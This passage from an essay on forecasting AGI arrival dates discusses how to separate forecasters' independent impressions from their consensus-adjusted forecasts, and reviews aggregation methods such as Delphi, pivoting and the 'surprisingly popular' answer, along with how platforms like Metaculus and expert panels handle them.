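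It is also unclear what counts as one's own evidence. Salamon and Rayhawk meant only evidence that a person has verified herself, while Aird and Grace also allow other people's reasons if they persuade her. Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for Overcoming Bias, liked the distinction but asked where the cut-off lay. He wondered whether someone who has just looked a fact up in an encyclopaedia has an impression, or someone who vaguely remembers doing so years ago. Another reader mentioned that Eastern Pomo, a Native American language, has verb endings that show whether a speaker knows something directly, heard or felt it, inferred it or got it from someone else.

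METR's report on Anthropic shows why the cut-off matters. Under the strict definition, outsiders can have no impression based on the report, since Anthropic withheld the most important evidence. Under the looser one, a forecaster convinced by METR's reasoning can count its estimate towards her own impression. If five forecasters do so, the average of their impressions counts METR five times, although all five have followed Aird's norms. To avoid this, they would have to say which part of their date comes from METR. Their impressions may also lean the same way because friends influence which arguments a person hears.

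A commenter on Aird's post accepted that the two views are hard to keep apart for long, and concluded that people whose main value to the community lies in sharing their opinions should make a habit of studying how things work and partly ignore what others believe. According to the commenter, this makes their beliefs a worse guide to their own decisions but makes the opinions they share more valuable to everyone else.

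### Which number to ask for

Whether to ask for final forecasts or impressions depends on how many people the listener can ask. A student who can consult only one of Viktor's four followers should ask for that follower's final forecast, which is typically off by about six years, rather than her impression, which is typically off by ten. A student who can ask Viktor and all four followers should ask for their impressions. Someone who has to make a decision without time to investigate is in the same position as the student who can ask only one person. One of Aird's readers gave the example of a doctor who prescribes medicine for a minor ailment, where the patient has little reason to look for flaws in the doctor's reasoning.

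A forecaster who gives two numbers risks having others repeat the wrong one. If a newspaper reports Tessa's impression of 2045 as her forecast, she will seem to reject her peers' views, though her final forecast is much earlier. The label "all-things-considered" may also confuse readers, because the AI Futures Project uses it in a wider sense. The project's model output is not an independent impression, since several people chose the assumptions together. Forecasters would probably be clearer if they stated what each number includes, for instance "2045 from my own model, 2033 after giving weight to five colleagues".

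### Separating private evidence from shared evidence

Some procedures partly separate people's own impressions from their final forecasts without relying on them to label their own views. The simplest is to collect forecasts in private before any discussion, as Ord did at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, adds further rounds. Participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and sometimes its reasons, and then revise. When Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research in 1999, twelve studies found the final Delphi answers more accurate than the average of the first round, and two found the opposite. The first round is still worth recording, but it isn't always the best forecast the group can make.

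Forecasters who answer privately in a first round can't copy each other's answers, but they may still rely on the same report. Asa Palley and Jack Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed asking each person for her own estimate and her guess at the average of everyone else's. Their method, which they call pivoting, uses the difference between the two.

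Suppose nine forecasters have read a report whose evidence points to 2030. Each also has private evidence as good as the report, and the private evidence points to 2040 on average. Each forecaster gives the report half the weight, so their average forecast is 2035. Each then predicts the others' forecasts. She knows they have read the report too, but she has to guess where their private evidence points, and her best guess is her own forecast. The predictions therefore give the report more weight than the forecasts do, and average 2032.5.

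The forecasts are 2.5 years later than the predictions, which shows that the private evidence points later than the report. The simplest version of pivoting moves the average by that difference again:

pivoted estimate = average forecast + (average forecast − average prediction)

This gives 2037.5. Someone who saw all the evidence would weight the report and the nine private pieces equally and forecast 2039. If each piece of evidence is typically off by ten years and the errors are unrelated, the plain average is typically off by 5.3 years, the pivoted estimate by 3.5, and the best possible estimate by 3.2. In several studies, Palley and Soll found that pivoting could significantly outperform the plain average.

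Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) used a similar idea for questions with a fixed set of answers in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*. Their method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that more people give than the group predicted. One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65 of 100 people wrongly say yes and expect 90% of the group to agree. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 70% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. On average, the group predicts 83% yes. Only 65% say yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. Across tests that included state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

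The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive in the way that some people know the capital of Pennsylvania, but the method has also been tested on forecasts. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2020) tried it on football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections. It did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions when applied to people who had shown expertise.

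Both methods also need people to be somewhat ignorant of each other's opinions. If all nine forecasters have seen that the group's average is 2035, they will predict an average of 2035, the difference between the actual and predicted averages will be zero, and pivoting will not change the average. This may happen often, because the AI timelines community publishes so many dates. The methods would probably work better on narrow questions that few people have discussed, such as how long a particular bottleneck in chip production will last.

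### Whether panels and platforms hide the crowd

Forecasting platforms differ in how well they protect first impressions. Metaculus hides the community's prediction for a while when a question opens, so that the earliest answers don't anchor the later ones. But its best-known questions about AGI opened in 2020, so anyone who comes to them now can see the community's date before entering her own. Prediction markets can't hide the crowd's view, because traders need to see the price. A trader who thinks the price is right has no reason to trade, so the market has no record of her agreement.

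Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel collect individual answers by questionnaire and publish the medians later, so respondents can't directly copy one another within a survey. But members of a recurring panel can read its earlier results and other public forecasts.

The institute came closest to the full procedure in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams and debated with people who disagreed, and the organisers recorded how their forecasts changed. On some questions, participants also predicted one another's forecasts, which pivoting uses. After months of discussion, the median AI expert still gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. The first-round forecasts made it possible to tell whether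 that gap existed before the debate or arose during it.

No major platform seems to routinely ask AI forecasters for both an impression and a final forecast. A platform could easily do this by asking for a date before showing the median, then inviting a revision and storing both answers. Some users would have seen the median elsewhere, so their first answers would not be pure impressions. But as short-range questions about AI resolved, the platform would build the record Grace wanted of whose impressions had been worth listening to.
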